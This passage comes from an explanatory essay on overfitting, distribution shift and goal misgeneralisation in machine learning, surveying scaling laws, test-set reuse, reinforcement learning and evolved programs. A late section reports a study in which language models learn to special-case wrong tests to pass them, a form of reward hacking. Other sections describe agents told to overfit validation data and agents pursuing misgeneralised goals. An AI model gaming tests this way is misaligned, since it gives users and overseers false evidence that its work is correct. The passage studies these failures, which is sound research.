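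Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further by combining the predictions of several separately trained models. Three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the predicted limit for a single model. As more such models were added, the loss was predicted to approach 3.34, or 3.27 if each model trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than would be best for a model on its own. These changes made the individual models more overfitted, but the models differed in their starting weights and in the order in which they read the text, so some of their errors averaged out. The standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match the loss predicted for combining larger models in this way. The improvement extended to three question-answering benchmarks, where the best combination beat the best model without the extra regularisation by 9% on average.

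*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the formula for predicted loss. This penalty grows faster than linearly as training data are repeated more. Strong weight decay cuts the penalty's coefficient by about 70%, which makes more epochs worthwhile. The best weight decay strength increases as computing power grows and data become scarcer.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, strongly affects the results of repeated training. It also reports improvements from dividing the text into different sequences on each pass, so that the model doesn't train on identical blocks every time. Another change was to use one set of weights, with weight decay, to represent tokens in both the input and the output. However, reaching the lowest loss can take too many consecutive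 steps to be practical. The experiments used dense models, in which every parameter is used for each token, and the results may differ for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

A sample of one should be the easiest to overfit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained language models on a single mathematics problem. The model made many attempts at the problem, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that had already trained on a great deal of mathematics, and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and five other benchmarks:

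| Problems used in training | Score on MATH500 | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% before step 100, but benchmark scores continued to rise. With one training problem, the average benchmark score rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

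Signs of overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps for the first problem and 1,800 for the second. At 1,024 attempts per step, the model had by then attempted the same problem well over a million times. Its reasoning on that problem turned into long, unintelligible text in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. Its reasoning on the test problems remained readable, and its scores stayed high.

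The training probably brought out abilities that the model already had. Before any training, it could usually do every step of the first problem except the final cube root. Wang and colleagues found that much of the improvement from some problems, and from the full set, may have come from learning to present answers in the expected format. Encouraging varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. A general habit like correct formatting depends little on which problem the model practises on. The model also generated new attempts at every training step, so it was not training on one fixed solution.

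The metric wasn't exact for the first problem, because the answer key gave a wind speed of 12.8 miles per hour and the correct value is about 12.7. The original model answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%, so its most common answer counted as wrong. Training on this problem still doubled the average benchmark score.

With the full set of 1,209 problems, the benchmark scores barely improved after about 1,000 steps and began to fall before training accuracy levelled off. In both cases, training accuracy was therefore a poor guide to when to stop training.

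Wang and colleagues chose their two main examples by ranking the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied during an earlier training run on the full set. But almost every problem they tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more, except for those so hard that the model rarely earned a reward.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extended the method to other sciences. Training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. Training on a synthetic problem designed to combine several subjects improved results more, and also beat training on larger datasets. We can infer little about such a problem from the bounds for random samples, because its designers wrote it to exercise skills that the tests require.

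### Why a perfect fit can be harmless

Linear regression shows how a model can fit every noisy label and still predict well. In the earlier example, a learner had 100 cases and fitted 50 useless features. Suppose that it has k useless features instead, all independent and normally distributed. Once k reaches the number of cases n, the model can fit the training labels perfectly, and beyond that point it can do so in infinitely many ways. Assume that the learner then chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as gradient descent does if it starts from zero. If the noise variance is σ², fitting the noise adds this much to the expected error on new cases:

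- for k < n − 1: σ²k / (n − k − 1)
- for k > n + 1: σ²n / (k − n − 1)

With n = 100 and σ² = 1, the results are:

| Useless features | Expected training error | Expected error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 110 | 0 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.01 |

When the number of features is close to the number of cases, the learner has almost no choice of solution and needs large coefficients to fit the noise. With 10,000 features, it can spread the noise thinly over all of them, and these small contributions largely cancel on a new case.

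In many problems the error first falls as the model picks up real patterns, then rises to a peak like the one in the table, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues named this double descent. The same formula shows that more data can hurt. With 200 useless features, the added error rises from 0.34 for 50 cases to 1.01 for 100 and about 21 for 190. Well-tuned regularisation can remove the peak. Kim and colleagues connect this theory to their results, in which larger language models kept improving once weight decay was strong enough.

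Spreading the noise thinly is not enough, because the learner may spread the signal thinly too. Add one useful feature with a variance of 1 and a true coefficient of 1, and let each of the 10,000 useless features have variance v. The learner prefers small coefficients, so it uses the useless features to explain part of the signal as well. The useful feature ends up with about this share of the weight it should have:

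n / (n + kv)

If v = 1, the share is 100/10,100, or about 1%, and the model predicts hardly better than one that always outputs zero. If v = 0.0001, the share is about 99%. The expected error on new cases is then about 1.02, close to the minimum of 1, even though the model fits all the noise in its training labels.

Bartlett and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020). A direction here means a combination of features, and it is unimportant if the data vary little along it. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise adds an error of

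σ² (k*/n + n/R)

where k* is the number of important directions and R is the effective number of unimportant ones. Overfitting is benign if there are few important directions compared with the number of cases, and many more unimportant ones, and if the learner also recovers the signal. In the example with v = 0.0001, k* is 1 and R is 10,000, so both terms are 0.01.

Most real systems probably don't meet these conditions fully. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) argues that neural networks which fit noisy labels perfectly often fall in the tempered class, where the noise does limited but lasting harm. A simple example is a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training case. Suppose the correct label is always predictable, but 10% of labels are wrong at random, in both training and testing. With plenty of data, the copied label disagrees with the test label if exactly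 one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The best possible error rate is 10%, and more data will not close the gap.

The class of overfitting can also depend on how heavily the learner penalises complex rules. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025) studies a learner that balances training errors against the length of a rule's description, with a weight λ on length. In the worst case, as the sample grows, overfitting is tempered if λ stays fixed at 1 or more. If λ is fixed below 1, overfitting is tempered only if few enough labels are wrong. If λ shrinks towards zero, overfitting can be catastrophic. The learner can approach the error of the best rule if λ grows with the sample, but it underfits if λ grows too quickly.

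### Reusing test sets

Researchers often use scores on a shared test set to choose between models and decide what to try next. After years of this, the test set is in effect part of the field's training data, and the usual theory predicts inflated scores.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for the image benchmark ImageNet by the original procedure and used it to score models from several years of research, as the blog post *train test split* (2025) recounts. The models ranked in much the same order as before, but their accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower.

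Lucky selection is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The original test set has 50,000 images. Under the bound for a fixed list of candidates, even the best of a million models would, with 95% probability, have a true accuracy at most 1.3 points below its score. The bound doesn't cover models designed in response to earlier scores, as later ImageNet models were. But if those models had exploited accidents of the old test set, the newest ones should have dropped the most, and they did not. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

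*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Competitors can submit many models and see their scores on a public test set, but a separate set decides the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public sets. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) likewise found no sign of overfitting from test-set reuse on a rebuilt test set for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

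Choosing a model by its test score is less safe when the test set is small. *train test split* simulated a benchmark with 400 training cases and 100 test cases, tried 24 versions of a model, and kept the one with the best test score. Over 600 simulations, that score exceeded the model's true accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average. If the versions had been equally good and their scores independent, the excess would have been about 5.6 points at an accuracy of around 91%, the level in one of the simulations. The actual excess was smaller partly because the versions were similar to each other.

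*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tests an explanation for why reusing a test set does so little harm. A successful method often consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule, and a short description can't contain much information about the quirks of one test set. If a model depends on the test set only through one of |M| possible messages, a bound like the earlier one applies, with |M| in place of the number of candidates. The bound holds even if researchers chose the message after seeing many scores.

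The experiments used AI agents as the researchers, because an agent can start with no memory of earlier work. One agent searched for good models on each of eight datasets, using scores on a validation set, which served as the reused test set. A second agent received only the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens, and it largely reproduced the first agent's performance. In one language-modelling task, a 16-token summary was enough, but performance dropped sharply with 8 tokens.

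In another experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. It did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 validation cases, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the first model's score was guaranteed to be within 2.4 points of its true accuracy, and the seventh improvement's score within 4.7 points, at 95% confidence overall.

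Bertran and colleagues also made the agents overfit by giving them access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used. These advantages disappeared when a new agent tried to reproduce the models from short summaries. The safety of ordinary reuse of validation data therefore depends partly on how people or agents search.

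The older studies may also be a poor guide to current language models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that these models train on huge collections of web text, so evaluators often don't know what text a model was trained on. A model may rank above a better one because its training data resembled the test more closely.

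### Does "overfitting" mean anything?

Ben Recht, who led the ImageNet study, thinks the concept of overfitting does more harm than good. In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (2025), he disputes the usual explanation that a more complex model has less bias but more variance. Squared error always decomposes into bias and variance, but this doesn't require one term to rise when the other falls, and both can be zero. He also objects to warnings about "model complexity", because very large models often predict well.

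In another post, Recht calls some common lessons "terrible advice", including that a model which fits its training data perfectly won't generalise, that good test results require regularisation, and that one shouldn't use a test set too many times. He recommends instead collecting as much data as possible, setting some aside as a test set, finding many models that fit the rest perfectly, and choosing the one with the lowest test error.

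The word "overfitting" covers several different things. According to *train test split*, Recht distinguishes statistical overfitting, caused by the limited size of a test set; adaptive overfitting, caused by using the test set too often; and contextual overfitting, caused by new data that differ from the old. *What is overfitting* (2021) similarly argues that it is often unclear which basic concept a newly named type of overfitting refers to.

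But the objection doesn't affect harmful overfitting, which is defined by comparing true risks. One can train the same model for 16 epochs and for many more, and measure both on new text. Kim and colleagues found that too many epochs made the loss worse, and this result requires no theory of complexity. KDnuggets' *Understanding overfitting* (2017) quotes the statistician Douglas Hawkins, who also defined overfitting by a comparison. In his definition, a model overfits if it is more complex than another that fits equally well. This is open to Recht's criticism, because it needs a measure of complexity and, as KDnuggets notes, there is no unique one.

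All the models in the procedure Recht recommends fit the training data perfectly, so an exact metric on that data gives them the same score, and choosing between them requires separate data. In a forum discussion of *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, one reader objected that choosing among endless models this way amounts to fitting the test set. That is true in the limit, but the competition results suggest that ordinary research stays well short of it.

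His scepticism about regularisation is justified in some settings but not in others. The Deep Bootstrap networks did well on new images after fitting their training images almost perfectly, while language models trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens needed up to 32 times the usual weight decay to perform best. Neither result is evidence about contextual overfitting, which is a form of distribution shift.

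## Training data that do not represent the real workload

A sample can misrepresent the workload by chance or because it was drawn from the wrong source. Chance differences average out as the sample grows, but differences caused by the source remain. If an email provider labels only mail from business customers and then filters everyone's mail, labelling more business mail will not give the filter any examples of private mail.

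Let P be the distribution that the sample really comes from, and let R_P(f) be the expected loss of model f on it. With an exact metric, the generalisation gap splits into two parts:

R(f) − R̂(f) = [R(f) − R_P(f)] + [R_P(f) − R̂(f)]

The shift part, R(f) − R_P(f), comes from the systematic difference between the workload and P. The random part, R_P(f) − R̂(f), comes from having only a finite sample of P.

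More data from the same source reduces the error from overfitting but not the error from unrepresentative data, as the earlier regression example shows. A learner uses least squares to fit a linear model with 50 independent, normally distributed features, and the noise variance is 1. Suppose the labels are delivery times in hours, measured against the summer average. The learner trains on summer deliveries, but the company uses the model in winter, when every delivery takes an hour longer. Because the predictions are right on average for summer, the extra hour adds exactly 1² = 1 to the expected squared error, however many summer deliveries the learner trains on.

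| Training cases | Training error | Error on new summer deliveries | Error in winter | Random part | Shift part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 3.02 | 1.52 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 1.34 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 2.005 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Doubling the data from 100 to 200 cases removes about 60% of the random part and none of the shift part. With 10,000 cases the random part is almost gone, but the model's error is still twice as large in winter as in summer. A test set of summer deliveries would not reveal the problem, however large it was, so the company would need some labelled winter deliveries.

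### Underspecification

The winter delay does the same amount of harm to every model that is right on average for summer. But models that do equally well on P often perform very differently in use.

Suppose a learner has to predict a number that always equals a measurement x₁. In the training data, another measurement x₂ is always identical to x₁. Every predictor of the form a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ is then perfect on the training distribution, whatever the value of a. In the workload, x₂ varies independently of x₁. If both have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is

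R = 2(1 − a)²

The error is 0 if the predictor relies entirely on x₁, 0.5 if it weights the two equally, and 2 if it relies entirely on x₂. These predictors all score the same on an exact metric, even with unlimited data from P, so the training method determines which one results. Gradient descent starting from zero would weight the two measurements equally, because that solution has the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

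In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in machine learning, underspecification. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

They distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favour the wrong model. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement that might not be in the rest of the image, so the best possible model on the training distribution had to use it, and every well-trained model would share that flaw. When the problem is underspecified, a model without the flaw would score just as well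 in training, but the score doesn't lead the learner to choose it.

D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The models performed equally well on ordinary held-out data, but their results varied on stress tests, which used data from a different instrument, for example, or broke down results by type of patient. If the only problem were that the training distribution was wrong for the task, all the models should have got worse together. The researchers found the same variation in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

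### Goal misgeneralisation

In reinforcement learning, underspecification can produce an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, the game Cobbe and colleagues used to measure the effect of limited training levels. During training, the coin was again the only source of reward and always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places the agent could reach.

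The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward throughout training, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports results for a similar agent. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and ran past it, so *CoinRun* suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

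The random part of the gap cannot explain this failure. In the experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, where the coin stayed at the end, agents still overfitted slightly with 16,000 training levels, but the gap in performance between training levels and new ones had become small. Another 100,000 levels of the same kind would only have given the agents more evidence that going right works.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. The baseline figure suggests that an agent that ignores the coin would miss it in about 45% of those levels, and so lose only about 0.9% of the coins available in training. That small loss was evidently enough to distinguish the two goals.

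In a maze game, the reward was a piece of cheese always placed in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large, even though it no longer perfectly predicted where the reward was.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had learned to value the keys, which were only a means to the reward.

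Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use such cases to argue that a correct specification is not enough. By a specification they mean the rule that scores the system's behaviour, such as a reward function. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training selects a model by its scores on the training data.
2. Two models can both score well there and behave differently elsewhere.
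3. Which of them training produces depends on the learning method's built-in preferences and on chance.

Even if the specification gives the right score in every possible situation, it affects training only through the situations that arise during training. The same is true of an exact metric.

Shah and colleagues count a failure in a new setting as goal misgeneralisation only if the model is still capable of the intended task there and its behaviour fits some other goal. They illustrate the distinction with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and collected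 repeated penalties, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. It did worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually have earned a total of 0 or 1.

A training set can also leave out situations that arise only later in a task. In another of their games, an agent earns rewards for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters nearby, so they learned to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the monster-free stage, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

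Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn continuously in a world where it was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became competent, it cleared nearly all the trees, so its earlier experience no longer represented the world it was in. It received almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint.

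### Language models

Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model asked the user for their values before answering. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when an expression had no unknowns, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", even though they had instructed it to give the answer once it knew all the values. The examples were all correct, but none showed the model answering without first asking a question.

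Newer models trained by reinforcement learning can also get worse on unfamiliar cases as training continues. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained a language model to carry out a computer-security task in automatically generated scenarios. It compared four rewards. One counted only success, and the others added bonuses for speed, low cost or both. At their best checkpoints, the four versions succeeded in 87% to 90% of held-out runs. By the end of training, this had fallen to between 75% and 87%, although success in training stayed high.

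Some of this decline may be due to chance. Each checkpoint had 100 held-out runs, so its measured success rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and the best of ten checkpoints probably scored above its true rate. That could explain the smallest drop, from 90% to 87%, but is unlikely to explain one from 90% to 75%. It is also unclear from the decline whether the training scenarios were too few or too unlike the held-out ones.

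### Training on correct answers only

In the cases so far, the sample left out situations that mattered. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), the training and test problems came from the same distribution and every training answer was correct, but the model still learned to cheat.

Each coding problem in the study came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A problem might ask for the smallest of three numbers, while the wrong test expected the answer 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass all the tests only by treating that input as a special case, which counted as cheating.

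The experiment had these steps:

1. The researchers gave the problems to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, with an instruction to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing the solution. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They generated ten answers per problem and selected honest ones. A language model checked the selection, and the researchers then inspected samples by hand and removed two or three cheating solutions that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
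3. They trained the model on these examples, including the reasoning before each answer, but without the instruction that had encouraged cheating.
4. They measured how often the trained model cheated on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. A control model, trained on honest answers with the encouraging instruction left in place, cheated less often than before. So the honest answers themselves did not cause the increase.

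The reasoning in the examples is a likely explanation. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In some, the model considered working around the wrong test but then wrote the correct program. The model produced this reasoning in response to the instruction. Training without the instruction taught it to reason this way unprompted, and on new problems it sometimes acted on that reasoning.

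Alternatively, the answers may have carried hidden statistical traces of the instruction, which would affect only models closely related to the one that wrote them. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, however, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Hidden traces are therefore not the whole explanation, though they may have contributed to the large effect in GPT-4o-mini. Several readers pointed out that training on the final programs without the reasoning would be a more direct test.

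The post also reports that this training produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on answers that all cheated. One reader objected that the comparison is uneven, because the model trained on cheating answers had the instruction encouraging cheating in its training prompts. Such examples can teach a model to cheat when told to. The researchers say their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. A wrong reward is more commonly suspected as the cause.

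Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the definition. Fitting the sample raised the rate of cheating on new problems, so this is harmful overfitting if cheating is the loss. But the preoccupation with tests came from how the researchers generated the data, not from an accident of these 146 examples, and 1,460 examples made the same way would have contained it too. The problems matched the workload, but the combination of a neutral prompt with reasoning written for a different prompt did not. In that sense the failure belongs to the part of the gap caused by distribution shift.

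The metric was also less perfect than the title suggests. It scored the final programs correctly, but the training loss rewarded the model for imitating everything in the examples, including reasoning that nobody had checked.

### Programs tuned on sample workloads

A system's workload is the set of jobs or requests it has to handle. Engineers tune programs on recorded samples of the workload, called traces, and hope that future traffic will be similar. Language models now do much of this tuning. In systems that follow Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs each version on a fixed set of traces, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The score is often a direct measurement of speed or cost, so the metric can be nearly exact even though the traces are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

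*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 11 problems, including how to decide when to use spot instances without missing a job's deadline. Spot instances are spare cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than regular ones but can become unavailable at any time. To limit overfitting, the search used only 30% of the traces. On the full set, the best evolved policy increased cost savings by an average of 7% over the best published policy. The full set includes the traces that guided the search, so this result does not measure performance on new traces alone.

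Cheng and colleagues list overfitting among the method's common failures. Their example is spot policies that collapse when machines become available in unfamiliar patterns. When the search used traces with only one availability pattern, the resulting policy did worse on other workloads, and adding more varied traces reduced the problem.

The amount of detail in the feedback also mattered. In a follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the search cut costs by 7.7% when given only the overall cost of each policy, 13.0% when also given the five worst scenarios, and 10.2% when given a full breakdown for every trace. The researchers attribute the weaker result with full detail to overfitting. Bertran and colleagues had found that an agent given almost no feedback did at least as well as agents given full scores, so the best amount of detail probably depends on the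 problem.

Tests on separate workloads have given mixed results:

- *Polymorph* (2026) evolved rules for an operating system's cache, which has to decide what data to discard from fast memory. On the short runs used in the search, the evolved rules were competitive with existing ones. On longer runs with unseen data, the best evolved rule improved throughput by 2.9% over the standard method of discarding the least recently used data. Two existing alternatives achieved 3.9% and 4.2%.
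- *AI-PROPELLER* (2026) evolved a policy for arranging a program's machine code in memory. The search used a test workload of only 100 modules, but the policy also worked well on a compiler with about 3,000 modules and on two database programs. On a very large search service it made no difference, so the researchers evolved a separate policy for that service.

In both cases, the mismatch reduced or eliminated the benefit. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for actual harm, using a tool that searches for valid workloads on which an AI-evolved program does worse than the human-written program it replaced. Across 30 evolved programs for five tasks, the tool found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 7 that caused crashes or invalid results, and 6 in solution quality.

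One task was to distribute language models over a cluster of processors so that no processor became overloaded. The human-written program placed each model on the processor with the lowest current load. An evolved version gave priority to large models with heavy demand, which worked well on the benchmark. On workloads with many small models in heavy demand, it could do worse than the original. The objective did not include model size, and the rule relied on a pattern in the sample, as the spam filter did with "Thursday".

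The tool is designed to search for bad cases, which may be rare in ordinary use, so these 49 weaknesses do not show that the evolved programs were worse on average. Most of the weaknesses concern time and memory, which the evaluators often left out of the score, so they partly reflect an incomplete metric.

Zhou and colleagues then repeated the search for one evolution system, this time penalising programs in which their tool found a weakness. The final programs no longer had the weaknesses, but some of the original improvement disappeared. Calculated from their scores, the gains over the human programs on the original benchmarks were:

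| Task | Ordinary search | Search with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | 50% | 4% |
| Placing models on processors | 20% | 0% |
| Reordering tables for faster queries | 5% | 3% |
| Balancing load within a model | 12% | 21% |
| Transferring data between clouds | 0% | 0% |

For the first two tasks, nearly all the measured progress depended on programs that failed elsewhere. The opposite was true for load balancing, so robustness does not always reduce performance on the benchmark.

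### Is distribution shift a form of overfitting?

There is a good case for distinguishing this problem from overfitting. Overfitting in the statistical sense means fitting the accidents of a sample, and more data from the same source fixes it. The CoinRun agent did not overfit in this sense, because going right was an excellent policy across the whole training distribution, and an agent trained on infinitely many such levels could have learned it just as well. Langosco and colleagues classify goal misgeneralisation as a failure to generalise outside the training distribution. The perfect-labels post says that its result is not goal misgeneralisation, because its training data were not underspecified relative to the test.

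A training sample can be too small or come from the wrong source, and both failures result from optimising on a stand-in for the real workload. Sohl-Dickstein's phrase "a proxy dataset" covers both. Systems researchers call both "overfitting", as Recht does with the category of contextual overfitting.

The boundary also depends on what counts as one case. Suppose a cloud company estimates the average cost of a policy over all its regions from k randomly chosen regions, with m independent hourly measurements in each. If costs vary between regions with variance 1 and between hours within a region with variance 100, the variance of the estimate is

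1/k + 100/(km)

With 10,000 hours from a single region, this is 1.01. Adding another 10,000 hours from the same region reduces it only to 1.005, while adding 10,000 hours from a second region reduces it to 0.505. An engineer can describe the error as a systematic bias towards one region in a huge sample of hours, or as ordinary sampling error in a sample of one region. The error shrinks as regions are added. The same applies to spot policies tuned on a single pattern of availability.

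This reinterpretation works only if the training conditions are roughly a random sample of the conditions in use. The coin's position in CoinRun was fixed by design, so the training levels were not an unlucky sample from a larger population of coin positions.

Not every failure under shift involves harmful overfitting, which requires that further fitting make performance on the workload worse. The CoinRun agent probably collected more randomly placed coins than an untrained agent would have, because it had learned to survive the obstacles. The agent that followed the wrong bot did worse than random behaviour, so training had made it worse at that workload.

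## How an imperfect metric can reduce overfitting

Even a sample from the right source contains chance patterns, and an imperfect metric can make the result less sensitive to them. It gives a lower expected squared error than the exact metric if the squared bias it adds is smaller than the variance it removes.

### Trading bias for variance

Suppose a company wants a single number m to predict how many hours late deliveries on a new route will be. The true average delay θ is 1 hour, and individual delays have a variance of 4. The company has records of n deliveries and wants a low squared error on future ones, so squared error is the exact metric. Setting m to the sample average ȳ minimises squared error on these records. Since ȳ equals θ on average and has a variance of 4/n, its excess risk is also 4/n.

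Adding m² to the loss on every delivery makes the metric wrong about individual cases. If a delivery is 1 hour late, predictions of 0 and 2 hours are equally far off, but their losses are now 1 and 5. The average loss is now lowest at m = ȳ/2. Halving the prediction divides its variance by four, to 1/n, but the prediction now averages 0.5 instead of 1, which adds a squared bias of 0.25.

| Deliveries n | Excess risk, exact metric (4/n) | Excess risk with m² added (1/n + 0.25) | Excess risk with the best penalty λm² |
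|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 (λ = 4) |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 (λ = 1) |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 (λ = 0.33) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.038 (λ = 0.04) |

With four deliveries, the wrong metric halves the excess risk. The two metrics do equally well with 12 deliveries, and with 100 the wrong one has more than six times the excess risk of the right one. More data reduces the variance but leaves the squared bias at 0.25, because the wrong metric has the same error on every new case.

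In the last column, the strength of the penalty varies. The best strength is λ = (σ²/n)/θ², where σ² is the noise variance, so it should fall as the amount of data grows. With 100 deliveries, even the best penalty improves only slightly on the exact metric.

Language models show a similar crossover. Weight decay works much like a penalty on squared weights, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* compares a strength of 1.0 with the usual 0.1 in models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. The stronger setting gives a higher loss when a model trains on its text only once, but a lower loss when the text is repeated enough times. The paper's fitted formula predicts the computing budget at which the stronger setting becomes better than the usual one.

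### The direction of the error

A metric doesn't help merely by being wrong. Here are four terms that the company could add to the squared error, with their effects when there are four deliveries:

| Added term | Resulting prediction | Variance | Squared bias | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ȳ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| m² | ȳ/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (m − 5)² | (ȳ + 5)/2 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| −m | ȳ + 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
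| −m²/2 | 2ȳ | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Only the first of the four helps. The second lowers the variance just as much, but it pulls the prediction halfway towards a delay of 5 hours, which is far from the truth. The third adds bias without changing the variance. The fourth rewards large predictions, so it increases both the bias and the variance.

A penalty λ(m − t)² pulls the prediction towards a target t. It lowers the excess risk only if

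(t − θ)² < (1 + 2/λ) σ²/n

With λ = 1 and four deliveries, the penalty reduces the excess risk only if the target is within about 1.7 hours of the true average. A weaker penalty can help even when the target is further off. With λ = 1/16, pulling towards 5 hours would lower the excess risk from 1 to 0.94. But to choose the strength this way, the company would have to know θ, the number it is trying to estimate.

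### Shrinkage that helps whatever the truth is

When there are at least three quantities to estimate, we can use the data to choose a safe strength. Stein's *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* (1956) proved that some other method always has a lower expected total error than the ordinary averages. James and Stein's *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961) gave a simple formula for one such method.

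Let X be a list of p sample averages, each with a variance of 1, and let ‖X‖² be the sum of their squares. The James–Stein estimate is

(1 − (p − 2)/‖X‖²) X

If p is at least 3, the James–Stein estimator's expected total squared error is below p, the expected total for the ordinary averages, whatever the true values are. It is 2 if all the true values are zero and rises towards p as they move away from zero.

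Suppose the company has ten routes with four deliveries each. Each route's average then has a variance of 1. For simplicity, let all the routes have the same true average delay, although the formula doesn't require this. The expected squared errors per route are:

| True average delay | Ordinary averages | Always halving | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
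| 3 hours | 1 | 2.50 | 0.93 |
| 10 hours | 1 | 25.25 | 0.99 |

Always halving is like training on a metric with a fixed error, and the harm it can do has no limit. The James–Stein formula adapts. If the averages are large compared with the noise, the true values are probably far from zero, so the formula shrinks the averages very little. It amounts to a penalty λ‖m‖² whose strength depends on the data:

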